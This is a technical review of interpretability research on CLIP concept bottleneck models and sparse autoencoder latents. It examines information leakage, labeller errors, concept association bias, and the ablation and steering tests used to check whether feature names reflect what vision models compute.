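Here is an invented example with m = 2 and three projections. A photo of a strawberry has z = (3, 1). Someone picks three directions at random and calls them "red", "with seeds" and "green leaves":

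red = 2z₁ + z₂ = 7

with seeds = z₁ − z₂ = 2

green leaves = z₁ + 3z₂ = 6

The original classifier scores strawberry as 4z₁ − z₂, which is 11, and tomato as z₁ + 2z₂, which is 5. A head that sees only the three concept scores can match both results:

strawberry = red + 2 · with seeds = 7 + 4 = 11

tomato = red − with seeds = 7 − 2 = 5

These formulas agree with the original classifier for every z. They also sound plausible, because a strawberry is red with seeds and a tomato is red with no seeds on the outside. But the names are arbitrary, and swapping "red" and "green leaves" would give equally accurate formulas that make no sense. The third score is redundant here, but a single score would not be enough. For example, z = (2, 3) also gives "red" a score of 7, but the original classifier scores tomato higher, 8 to 5.

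Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, not a flat one. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that enough random projections still preserve the distances between points on such a surface. The number needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the activations may then require a nonlinear head, and the surface's low dimension is a hypothesis. A long concept list makes that hypothesis unnecessary. CLIP's RN50 image vector has 1,024 numbers, so its projections onto any 1,024 linearly independent directions determine it completely, and the ImageNet vocabulary of Shi and colleagues has 4,751 phrases.

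To test the argument, Schmalwasser and colleagues fixed a set of random directions and trained only a linear head, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. As they added directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's RN50 approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a separate linear decoder reconstructed the original activations more accurately. They found the same pattern on birds, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset.

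The problem is easiest to see in bottlenecks that are linear throughout, such as the label-free bottleneck. If W₁ turns the image vector v into concept scores and W₂ turns those into class scores, the result is W₂W₁v, and W₂W₁ is just another matrix. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built one linear bottleneck with random strings of letters as concepts, such as "hboxpfschan", and another with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Both were more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes.

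### Information leakage

Researchers call this kind of problem information leakage, in which concept scores carry information that the concepts themselves do not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the class than the true concept label does. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept.

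*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* measures task leakage as

leakage(j) = max(0, (I(ĉ(j); y) − I(c(j); y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ(j) is the predicted score for concept j, c(j) is its true label and y is the class. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the class. Suppose that half the pictures in a dataset show strawberries, the other half show ripe tomatoes, and all the fruit is red. The true label for "red" is always 1, so it provides no information about the class. If the predicted score is 0.9 for every strawberry and 0.8 for every tomato, it identifies the class perfectly. The score then provides one bit of information about the class, and H(y) is also one bit, so leakage is 1 even though the scores are correctly high for every fruit.

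Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but leaks can also come from the training labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines VLG-CBM, a bottleneck that learns its concepts from the outputs of an object detector. For each training picture, the detector looks only for the phrases listed for the picture's true class. When random phrases such as "bird pizza" replaced all the concept names, the classifier could still predict correctly from just one or two concepts. If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of one species, it can find it only there, so the bottleneck learns the phrase as a label for that species.

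Some models also give the head more than the concept scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector but shows the user a single score. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the species from the displayed scores alone, using CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Their linear classifier reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 76.91% for the model itself. A linear classifier trained on the hidden vectors reached 74.98%, so the vectors contained most of the information missing from the scores.

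Saralajew and colleagues accept that a classifier may need some leakage to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. If the list has no phrase for the shape of a beak, the classifier can either do without that information or get it through the scores for other concepts. Getting it through other scores may improve accuracy, but it makes the names of those scores less reliable descriptions of what they measure.

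Leakage and misnaming can also occur separately. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one bottleneck that predicted every concept correctly and another that got nearly half of them wrong on the pictures it had to classify. They then measured how much irrelevant concepts contributed to a class score. The bottleneck with correct concept predictions scored worse, at 0.56 against 0.41, so its head was using leaked information.

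### Replacing the trained head

A trained head can adapt to wrong concept scores, so Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with an oracle head, a fixed rule that gives the correct class for any set of true concepts. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the oracle should classify well.

This test needs a dataset with a known correct rule. It used Elements, a collection of synthetic pictures whose objects have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. There are 36 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.028. The bottlenecks were built on a small convolutional network, and CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO only supplied the concept labels for training. DINOv3 is a more recent image model that can also compare pictures with text, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes text descriptions.

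| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| True labels, but on visually different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained heads were almost perfectly accurate in every row, so their accuracy did not show that anything was wrong. The bottleneck in the fourth row had learned its concepts from abstract patterns, where it recognised 98% of them correctly. It was much less accurate at recognising them in the objects it had to classify, and the trained head's accuracy did not show this either.

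Concept accuracy is also misleading. Grounding DINO's labels gave the second-highest concept accuracy in the table but the worst result with the oracle. Each picture shows only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, there must be at least ten concepts, and a model that always predicts "absent" is right at least 70% of the time. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, Grounding DINO had difficulty detecting the concepts that were present. The bottleneck may have learned to predict "absent" too often, which would give the oracle almost no information to use.

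Geometric shapes on a white background look nothing like the photographs that these labellers learned from, and Schmalwasser and colleagues blame this difference for Grounding DINO's failure. The score of 0.04 therefore shows how completely a trained head can hide bad labels, but it is weak evidence of how often Grounding DINO mislabels photographs. The test would also be hard to repeat on most photographs, because nobody can write an exceptionless rule that derives "strawberry" from "red" and "with seeds".

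### Random and systematic label errors

The first row of the table may seem surprising, since a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Flipping 25% of the labels for "red" at random lowers the average label from 1 to 0.75 among pictures with red in them and raises it from 0 to 0.25 among the others. The best prediction is still higher for pictures with red, and no other feature helps to predict the label. With enough pictures, the bottleneck therefore still learns to separate red pictures from the others, but with a smaller gap between their scores.

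Now suppose that the labeller makes no random mistakes but labels every picture that contains a cardboard punnet "red". Punnets now help to predict the label, so the bottleneck learns to respond to them. With more training pictures, it would reproduce the labeller's mistake more accurately.

For bottlenecks whose concept scores come from a single linear layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when label errors do harm. They take the weights that best fit the labeller's answers and ask whether a small change would bring them closer to the true labels. The direction of that change is proportional to

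average of (labeller's answer − true label) · activation

If this is zero for every concept and every activation, the labeller's mistakes have not changed the weights. That happens if the labeller makes no errors, or if its errors are unrelated to anything the network represents. Random flips don't meet the condition exactly, because they can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. They weaken the concept scores but do not tie them to some other feature, such as a punnet.

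Given this condition, labellers can be compared by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the best choice by this criterion, but the ranking from the oracle head was the reverse. The three values are close together, and correlation ignores the size of the errors, which also matters according to their own analysis. On this evidence, the measure can show that errors are systematic but can't be used alone to choose a labeller.

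They also compared the labellers' answers with human annotations for 50 attributes in the bird dataset. All three labellers' errors correlated significantly with the network's activations, while random flips did not. Systematic errors therefore also occur on natural photographs, but without an oracle-head result for birds, it isn't clear how much they distort the concepts.

### Photographs with and without the concept

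A more direct test compares CLIP's scores for a concept on photographs that show it and photographs that don't. All the photographs have to be of the same class. Otherwise, a score for "tail" could be higher for foxes than for cars because it responds to foxes rather than to tails.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for parts of animals, objects and buildings in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept, they drew three groups of photographs. The first showed a class that usually has the part, with the part visible, the second showed the same class without the part visible, and the third showed a class that never has it. They repeated the draw ten times. The table shows the photographs' average similarity to the concept's name, apparently multiplied by 100.

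| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the group without the visible part had a higher average score than the group with it. A score that did not depend on the part would fail about half the time. Averaging also reduces the effect of differences between individual photographs, so even a weak response to the part should have been easier to detect in groups than in single photographs.

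The part isn't visible in either of the last two groups, yet their scores on ImageNet differ by 4.36. Within the same class, showing the part raises the score by only 0.17. A high score for "tail" therefore mostly means that the picture shows the kind of thing that has a tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues use the term "concept hallucination" for cases where CLIP infers a concept from its context when the concept isn't in the picture.

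This is stronger evidence than the Elements results because it comes from photographs and uses CLIP's own scores. But it covers only parts, some of them small. The photographs also weren't edited to remove the part. A fox without a visible tail may be facing the camera or fill the frame, and these differences could themselves change the score.

### Recognising the species instead of the attribute

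Labels from people don't necessarily solve the problem. In the bird dataset, one worker per photograph recorded which attributes were present, but bottlenecks usually train on the species-wide majority votes that Koh and colleagues introduced. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. A bottleneck that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the species labels. Saralajew and colleagues' standard bottleneck reached 94.78%, which requires predicting attributes typical of the species that the worker didn't see in the photograph.

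They also trained classifiers on the workers' labels without the photographs, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while bottlenecks commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because workers make mistakes and a label such as "brown wing" omits the shade of brown. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the concept scores contain much more information than the listed attributes.

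To find out where the scores come from, Saralajew and colleagues built a bottleneck that computes each one from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. With species labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The bottleneck mostly computed wing and tail scores from the head, which is a good guide to the species. With the workers' labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. Small patches therefore don't ensure that a score measures its attribute, since the labels also influence which patch the bottleneck uses.

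In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random region. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, with almost no reason for the change visible in the concept scores.

These models were trained on human labels, but Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result for the label-free bottleneck, which learns from CLIP's scores. Its concept scores kept 87–90% of their value when the relevant region was deleted. That percentage is hard to interpret without the score for a picture that never contained the part, which might also be well above zero.

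### Purple lemons

CLIP is much better at colours than the results for parts might suggest, but it can assign them to the wrong object. In *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), Yamada, Tang and colleagues showed CLIP a picture of a lemon beside an aubergine and asked it to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP chose purple, and when they asked about the aubergine, it chose yellow.

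They repeated this with 494 pictures made by placing two kinds of fruit or vegetable side by side. CLIP named the colour of a single object almost perfectly. When there were two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and it gave the other object's colour about 80% of the time.

Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the text as an unordered bag of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, but nothing in the prompt accounts for the aubergine. The word "purple" does, so a prompt that includes it matches the whole picture better. They call this concept association bias.

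If this explanation is right, the bias should depend on the usual link between an object and its colour. A test of this prediction used generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP still named the colour of a single object correctly about 80% of the time. With two objects, it chose each colour almost equally often, so it no longer favoured the other object's colour but still did not reliably match each colour to its object.

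The bias also appears outside these simple pictures. Yamada and colleagues examined 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to colour questions about everyday photographs and attributed about half to this bias. In one photograph, a banana appeared with black-and-white portraits, and CLIP gave the banana's colour as black. They found the same bias for parts, such as a cat's tail or a car's wheel, in 356 computer-generated scenes. OFA, a model that learned only by generating text, showed little or no bias.

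These results are partly reassuring for a bottleneck, because a score for "red" probably does respond to red, even on a fruit that is rarely red. But the score describes the whole picture, and a reader who sees "strawberry, because red" will assume that the strawberry itself is red. An unripe strawberry on a red tablecloth could get a high score for "red" because of the tablecloth.

### What real attribute names contribute

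Random strings often work almost as well as real attributes, as they did when they replaced descriptors in prompts. Gare and colleagues compared the two by describing each image by its similarities to as many as 1,024 phrases, without class names, and training a linear classifier on these similarities. Real attributes still worked better than random strings, which suggests that the names carry some information.

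| What the classifier receives | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities to random strings | 65.37% | 24.26% | 37.26% |
| Similarities to attributes from one visual collection | 69.83% | 27.65% | 42.61% |
| Similarities to attributes from several sources | 71.05% | 30.36% | 46.61% |
| CLIP's image vector | 73.10% | 33.04% | 52.15% |

The attributes from several sources beat random strings by 5.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by 9.4 on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and similar images. The single collection, with only 634 attributes, also beat random strings on both. Gare and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the vocabulary matters.

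The reconstruction argument suggests a narrower interpretation, that random strings may do worse because their text vectors are all similar. CLIP's image vector has 1,024 numbers here, so the scores for 1,024 random strings with linearly independent text vectors would be enough to recover it. A perfectly trained linear classifier would then be as accurate on those scores as on the image vector. But if the text vectors are similar, the scores rise and fall together, and ordinary training has trouble using the small differences between them. The text vectors of real attributes probably point in more varied directions, including ones along which photographs differ.

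On this reading, the words help find useful directions, but the result doesn't show that each score measures the attribute it is named after. Ordinary English phrases unrelated to appearance would be a useful extra control, because they might be as varied as the attributes.

When Tapli and colleagues made the concept predictor nonlinear, so that the two steps no longer reduce to a single matrix, replacing GPT-3's phrases with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points. The same replacement hardly affected the linear version. They argue that the nonlinear step forces the classifier to rely on its concepts. The result shows that accuracy now depends on the choice of phrases, but accuracy with random strings also varied more from run to run, so the predictor may simply have had trouble learning meaningless targets. They say that their final model, which uses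 this predictor, still needs to be checked for leakage.

They also measured how selective the scores are before any classifier is trained. For each image, they took the 100 phrases with the highest scores, converted the scores to probabilities and calculated the entropy. Entropy is highest, at 4.605, when all 100 phrases score equally, and lower values mean a few phrases stand out. On ImageNet photographs, the average was 3.660 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.504 for phrases about Roman law and 4.565 for random strings, so the model clearly distinguished relevant phrases from irrelevant ones. On bird photographs, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 4.305 for the dataset's own attributes and 4.491 for phrases about Roman law.

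## Switching features on and off inside the image encoder

SAE latents seem more likely to describe CLIP itself than a bottleneck's concepts do, because the SAE learns them from CLIP's own activations. But an SAE learns to reconstruct those activations, including information that may never affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies language models, argues that a causal claim about a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the result.

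### Changing a single latent

To find out what latent k contributes to a photo's label, a tester takes five steps:

1. Run the image encoder up to the layer where the SAE sits and record the activation v.
2. Encode v into the sparse code z.
3. Replace the entry z(k) with a chosen value z′(k) and leave the other entries alone.
4. Decode the new code and add back the error ε(v), the part of v that the SAE failed to copy.
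5. Run the remaining layers and compare the class scores with the original ones.

Most of this cancels out, because v = Dz + b + ε(v):

v′ = Dz′ + b + ε(v) = v + (z′(k) − z(k)) · d(k)

Here d(k) is the column of D for latent k, so the edit moves the activation along a single direction. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) multiply the latent's activation by a factor γ, so the change is (γ − 1) · z(k) · d(k).

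Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error can do more damage than editing a latent. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, replaced the vector that becomes CLIP's output with the SAE's reconstruction of it, without editing any latent. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fell from 56.64% to 36.33%. A tester who edited a latent without adding the error back would wrongly attribute that loss to the edit.

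If the SAE sits on the final image vector, only the comparison with the text vectors remains. Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to "strawberry" and 0.24 to "lemon", and one latent has an activation of 0.5. Its direction has a dot product of 0.20 with the strawberry vector and 0.05 with the lemon vector. Setting the latent to zero gives

strawberry = 0.30 − 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.200

lemon = 0.24 − 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.215

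and the classifier switches to lemon. Rescaling the image vector to length 1 afterwards divides both scores by the same number, so it does not change the order. As with a linear head, anyone can calculate the result in advance, and the latent's name plays no part in it.

In a middle layer, the same edit changes the input to attention and other nonlinear steps, which may amplify or cancel it, so the tester has to run the network to see the effect. The tester must also choose which patches to edit. Joseph and colleagues edited every patch, while Gu and colleagues edited only the smallest set of patches that held 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four.

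### Turning latents up

To measure how precisely a latent can steer CLIP, Joseph and colleagues calculated a steerability score from CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words:

S(k) = average over images of Σ (P̃(w) − P(w))², summed over the words w

P(w) is the probability of word w before steering and P̃(w) is its probability after. If the latent moves nearly all the probability to one word that had almost none before, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, the score is about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues count a latent as steerable above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

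They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the layers of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of latents were steerable. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents they tested (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these, including a "dragon" latent, moved all the probability to one word. A latent labelled "apache" spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aviation" and "rescue".

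The share was similar for the model's own neurons (the individual numbers in its activation vectors), so the SAE's advantage comes from having more latents. In a sample of a quarter of each, steering the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and steering the neurons reached about 50. But the sample contained about 12,000 latents and only 192 of the 768 neurons, so the neurons reached more words per unit tested.

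Joseph and colleagues also used a very high strength, setting each latent to 150 because larger values changed nothing further. A simplified example with two numbers per activation shows the effect. If two photos have activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), adding 150 along the first axis gives (153, 4) and (148, 5). After rescaling to length 1, these become (0.9997, 0.026) and (0.9994, 0.034), so two different photos now have almost the same vector. Little more than a normalisation and a projection follows the encoder's last layer, so at full strength the score for a latent in that layer mostly describes which words its direction points towards. The score doesn't show how much the latent contributes at ordinary activation levels.

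Random directions of the same length would be the natural comparison. CLIP has to distribute its probability over the 5,000 words, so even a random direction will favour some of them. The score also rises when the original words lose probability. If steering reduced the probability of a photo's best word from 0.4 to zero, that alone would add 0.16 to the photo's score.

Joseph and colleagues consider the opposite problem, that a low score might underrate a latent. The latent might work only in combination with others, the strength might push the activations too far outside their usual range, or the vocabulary might lack the right word. One latent never converged on a single word, but most of the ten words it promoted most strongly were related, including "sand", "desert", "beach" and "shell".

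*Sparse CLIP* avoids reconstruction error because its features are part of the model from the start. In one experiment, its image encoder is connected to a language model that describes pictures. For each picture, the researchers set the strongest features of the true label to zero and turn up those of another label chosen at random. The descriptions move towards the new label, and the effect grows in proportion to the strength of the edits and the number of features changed. Because both edits are made together, the result can't separate the effect of removing the old features from that of adding the new ones.

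### Turning latents off

Ablation comes closer to testing ordinary use, because it removes something the model computed for the picture. Joseph and colleagues used it on two datasets where a classifier can take a shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell men from women, and the shortcut was blond hair. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut was the background, which misleads a classifier when a waterbird appears on land.

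They compared each latent's average activation on pictures with and without the shortcut, then set to zero all the latents that were more active with it. They used validation pictures to set how large the difference had to be. Under a strict version of the rule, they looked for gains in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Under a relaxed version, they prioritized the worst group and accepted losses of up to four percentage points in the other groups.

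The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test pictures, using the best layer and SAE in each case.

| Set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Selected latents | 81.11% | 86.67% | 24.61% | 36.60% |
| Random latents | 77.78% | 78.89% | 22.43% | 22.59% |
| Selected neurons | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 22.43% |

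The relaxed results are more convincing than the strict ones. In both of the best relaxed cases, overall accuracy also rose, from 92.78% to 94.72% on CelebA and from 68.81% to 70.07% on Waterbirds, so the worst group did not gain at the expense of the rest. The strict gains are small. All the CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, and if that is its size, the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% means six more photographs classified correctly.

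The random latents are a weaker control than they seem. In the layers Joseph and colleagues examined, between 300 and 700 of the 49,152 latents were typically active on a patch, or about 1%. A latent drawn at random is usually already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. This probably explains why most of the random ablations left accuracy unchanged. Ablating random latents that were as active as the selected ones would test whether blondness matters or whether removing any active latents has the same effect.

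The same method also reduced the effect of typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word, such as "tiger", on an object. Joseph and colleagues added text to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and found the latents in CLIP's last layer that responded to the text. They then added latents with similar directions, for a total of 495. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on three collections of attacked pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

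Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a trained token to the text prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections. The SAE method was better on one of the three. Combining the two methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%. The small loss on ordinary pictures is evidence that the latents mostly carry information about written words, since removing 495 generally useful latents should have done more harm.

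### Removing attention heads

Researchers had ablated parts of CLIP's image encoder before anyone applied SAEs to it in this way. An attention head is a component that gathers information from the different patches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. Apart from a normalisation step, which they handle separately, the final image vector is a sum:

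image vector = input term + Σ attention terms + Σ MLP terms

An MLP is a small network in each layer that processes one patch at a time. The attention terms split further into one contribution per head, so the decomposition needs no SAE and has no reconstruction error.

Gandelsman and colleagues removed a term by replacing it with its average over the ImageNet validation pictures. The average keeps what the pictures have in common, so this is a gentler edit than setting the term to zero. Replacing every MLP term at once lowered the accuracy of a large model, ViT-L/14, only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms made little difference until the replacements reached the last four layers.

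To describe the heads in those layers, they had ChatGPT write 3,498 sentences about images. For each head, their algorithm picks the sentence whose text vector explains the most variation in the head's output. It then subtracts that vector's direction from the output and repeats the search. One head got sentences about colours, another about shapes, and another about places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea".

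They read these sentences to decide which heads dealt with location, then replaced those heads' contributions with averages and tested three models on Waterbirds. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads in five trials and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
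| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing random heads, the control, raised accuracy by ten points on ViT-L/14. An edit can raise worst-group accuracy just by shifting predictions toward the class the classifier had predicted too rarely. Only the gain beyond the control, about 15 points for ViT-L/14 and five or six for the other two, can therefore support the heads' descriptions.

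This is one of the better tests of head labels in this literature. The descriptions came from an outside language model, but Gandelsman and colleagues used them to choose the heads before the ablation, and the result matched what the descriptions implied. It supports a broad label such as "location", but a head that responded to large areas of blue and green would also pass the test.

The sum covers only each component's direct contribution to the image vector. An MLP can also change what later attention heads pass on, and replacing its direct term would miss this. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measures these indirect effects for neurons inside the MLPs of ViT-B/32. The effects are largest in moderately late layers, and each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Averaging over all of ImageNet could make such a neuron look useless,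 so testers need images on which the feature is active.

### Steering along all active latents

Chatzoudis and colleagues developed Visual Sparse Steering to improve classification without labels. The method multiplies all of a picture's active latents by the same factor γ > 1. It then adds the resulting change, scaled by λ, to the original activation and restores the activation's original length. With SAEs trained on each dataset's unlabelled pictures, accuracy for ViT-B/32 rose from 61.07% to 64.52% on CIFAR-100, from 51.76% to 52.69% on birds and from 56.64% to 58.14% on Tiny-ImageNet.

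Their own algebra shows that the gains need not depend on what the latents represent. The change from decoding γz instead of z is (γ − 1)Dz, and Dz equals v − b − ε(v). With α = λ(γ − 1), the steered activation before its length is restored is therefore

v + α(v − b) − αε(v)

The offset b is close to the average activation, so the method moves each image's activation further from the average, apart from an error term. If the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, this error would be zero, and every SAE with the same b would give the same result, whatever its latents represented. A control could make the same move without an SAE by using the average activation in place of b. If this raised accuracy as much, the method's gains would not be evidence that CLIP uses the latents individually.

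The error term explains when the method fails. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = ‖ε(v)‖² / ‖v − average activation‖²

which is above 1 when the SAE copies an activation worse than the average would. For pictures with a high FVU, they skip the steering and use plain CLIP. They set the limit from unlabelled CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training pictures. The table shows one such limit, which 95% of those pictures met. One SAE, trained on those two datasets and the birds, served for all the rows.

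| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Steering every picture | With the fallback | Share of pictures steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.62% | 99.97% |
| Birds | 51.76% | 48.81% | 51.76% | 0.04% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.00% |
| Food | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.71% | 0.02% |
| Satellite images | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.39% | 63.15% |

The fallback prevented the large losses on birds and aircraft. It also removed a small gain on food and still allowed steering on most satellite images, where steering did slight harm. High reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low error doesn't guarantee that the edit will help.

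Chatzoudis and colleagues also changed the latents selectively. They retrieved pictures similar to the input and steered towards the latents more active in neighbours of one class than in the others. With the neighbours' true labels, accuracy rose by up to 21.44 points. They conclude that the latents best for reconstructing an activation are often not the best for classifying the picture. However, much of the gain came from the labels. Making the same contrast directly between CLIP's vectors, without an SAE, gave 81.85% on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, compared with 81.95% using the latents. On Tiny-ImageNet, the direct contrast did better, with 80.38% against 73.27%.

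### Features that can be read but have no effect

SAE latents can match human-readable categories more often than random directions do. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that were active on nearly all the ImageNet classes in some category of the dictionary database WordNet, and on no other classes. They found 479 among 491,520 latents, and only six among the same number of random vectors. Their encoder was DINOv2, which is not a CLIP-style model. The comparison shows that an SAE finds some orderly features, but it doesn't test whether those features affect the encoder's output.

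Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the gap between reading and use in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network squeezed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never became active when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, two matched latents failed in this way.

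Bal traces some of these failures to pairs of features that the network stores in opposite directions. For example, if "red" and "striped" point in exactly opposite directions, a latent for "red" also matches "striped" perfectly, apart from the sign. But a striped object pushes that latent below zero, and the SAE sets negative values to zero, so the latent does not activate.

Ablation then finds no effect for "striped", while steering along the same line with the correct sign still changes it. In five such pairs, Bal found that ablation had exactly zero effect while steering was precise. So steering can work through a latent that the feature never activates, and an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction. These results come from an easy, artificial case. In a published SAE for the language model GPT-2, Bal matched only seven of 83 concepts to latents, and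 one of the seven was inert.

### Checking the latent's name

Steering at the final image vector can confirm a latent's name simply because of how the name was chosen. Rao and colleagues name a latent after the word whose text vector is nearest to the latent's direction. Turning the latent up moves the image vector along that direction, which raises its similarity to the nearest word more than to any other. A latent named "dragon" will therefore steer towards "dragon" even if it is never active on pictures of dragons. In Bal's GPT-2 test, the same few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which shows why a nearest match is weak evidence.

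The steerability score of Joseph and colleagues also does not measure whether a latent's name is accurate. They point out that a latent could score well by promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally.

Gu and colleagues try to make a latent's meaning visible by changing its value in the patch activations and using a decoder to turn them back into a picture. In one example, the pictures that activated a latent most showed birds with pale tails, but the birds varied in pose and flight. Turning the latent up made the tail whiter, which pointed to colour rather than pose or flight.

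They tested whether such pictures help predict activations. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, had to pick which of two similar photographs activated a latent more, so random guessing would be right half the time. The encoder in the table is SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model.

| What GPT-5.6-Terra received | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text description of the latent | 59.8% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
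| Example pictures with high and low activations | 67.9% | 69.4% | 73.5% |
| The same examples and the decoded edits | 69.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |

The same language model had written the descriptions from the pictures that activated the latent most strongly, and they did little better than guessing on birds and cars. Adding decoded edits to the example pictures raised the score by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The test is about the latent's activation rather than the class label, so it helps assess the latent's name but doesn't show whether the latent is used causally.

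Gu and colleagues also studied DINOv3, which is not a CLIP-style model because its image encoder did not learn by matching pictures with captions. In this model, they also steered latents of the vector that summarises the whole picture. The decoder accepts only patches, so they used gradients to find the patch latents that most influenced the target, then edited those together.

To check the edits, they fed the decoded pictures back into the encoder. The target latent moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for these whole-picture latents and 64.4% of the time for single patch latents. More than a third of the patch edits failed to produce a picture with the intended change, and either the SAE or the decoder could have caused this. The check doesn't test whether a latent responds to edits to the original photograph.

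### Controls for an internal intervention

A changed output can have several causes, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Worry | Control |
|---|---|
| Any push of this size would change the output | Push equally far along random directions, at the same layer and on the same patches |
| The removed latents were merely more active than others | Remove random latents with similar activations on the same pictures |
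| The chosen value never occurs in practice | Replace the activation with its average, or with a value recorded from another real photograph |
| The SAE's copying error caused the change | Add the error back, and also test the copy without editing a latent |
| The direction matters but its name is wrong | State beforehand which classes should gain or lose, and compare rival names |

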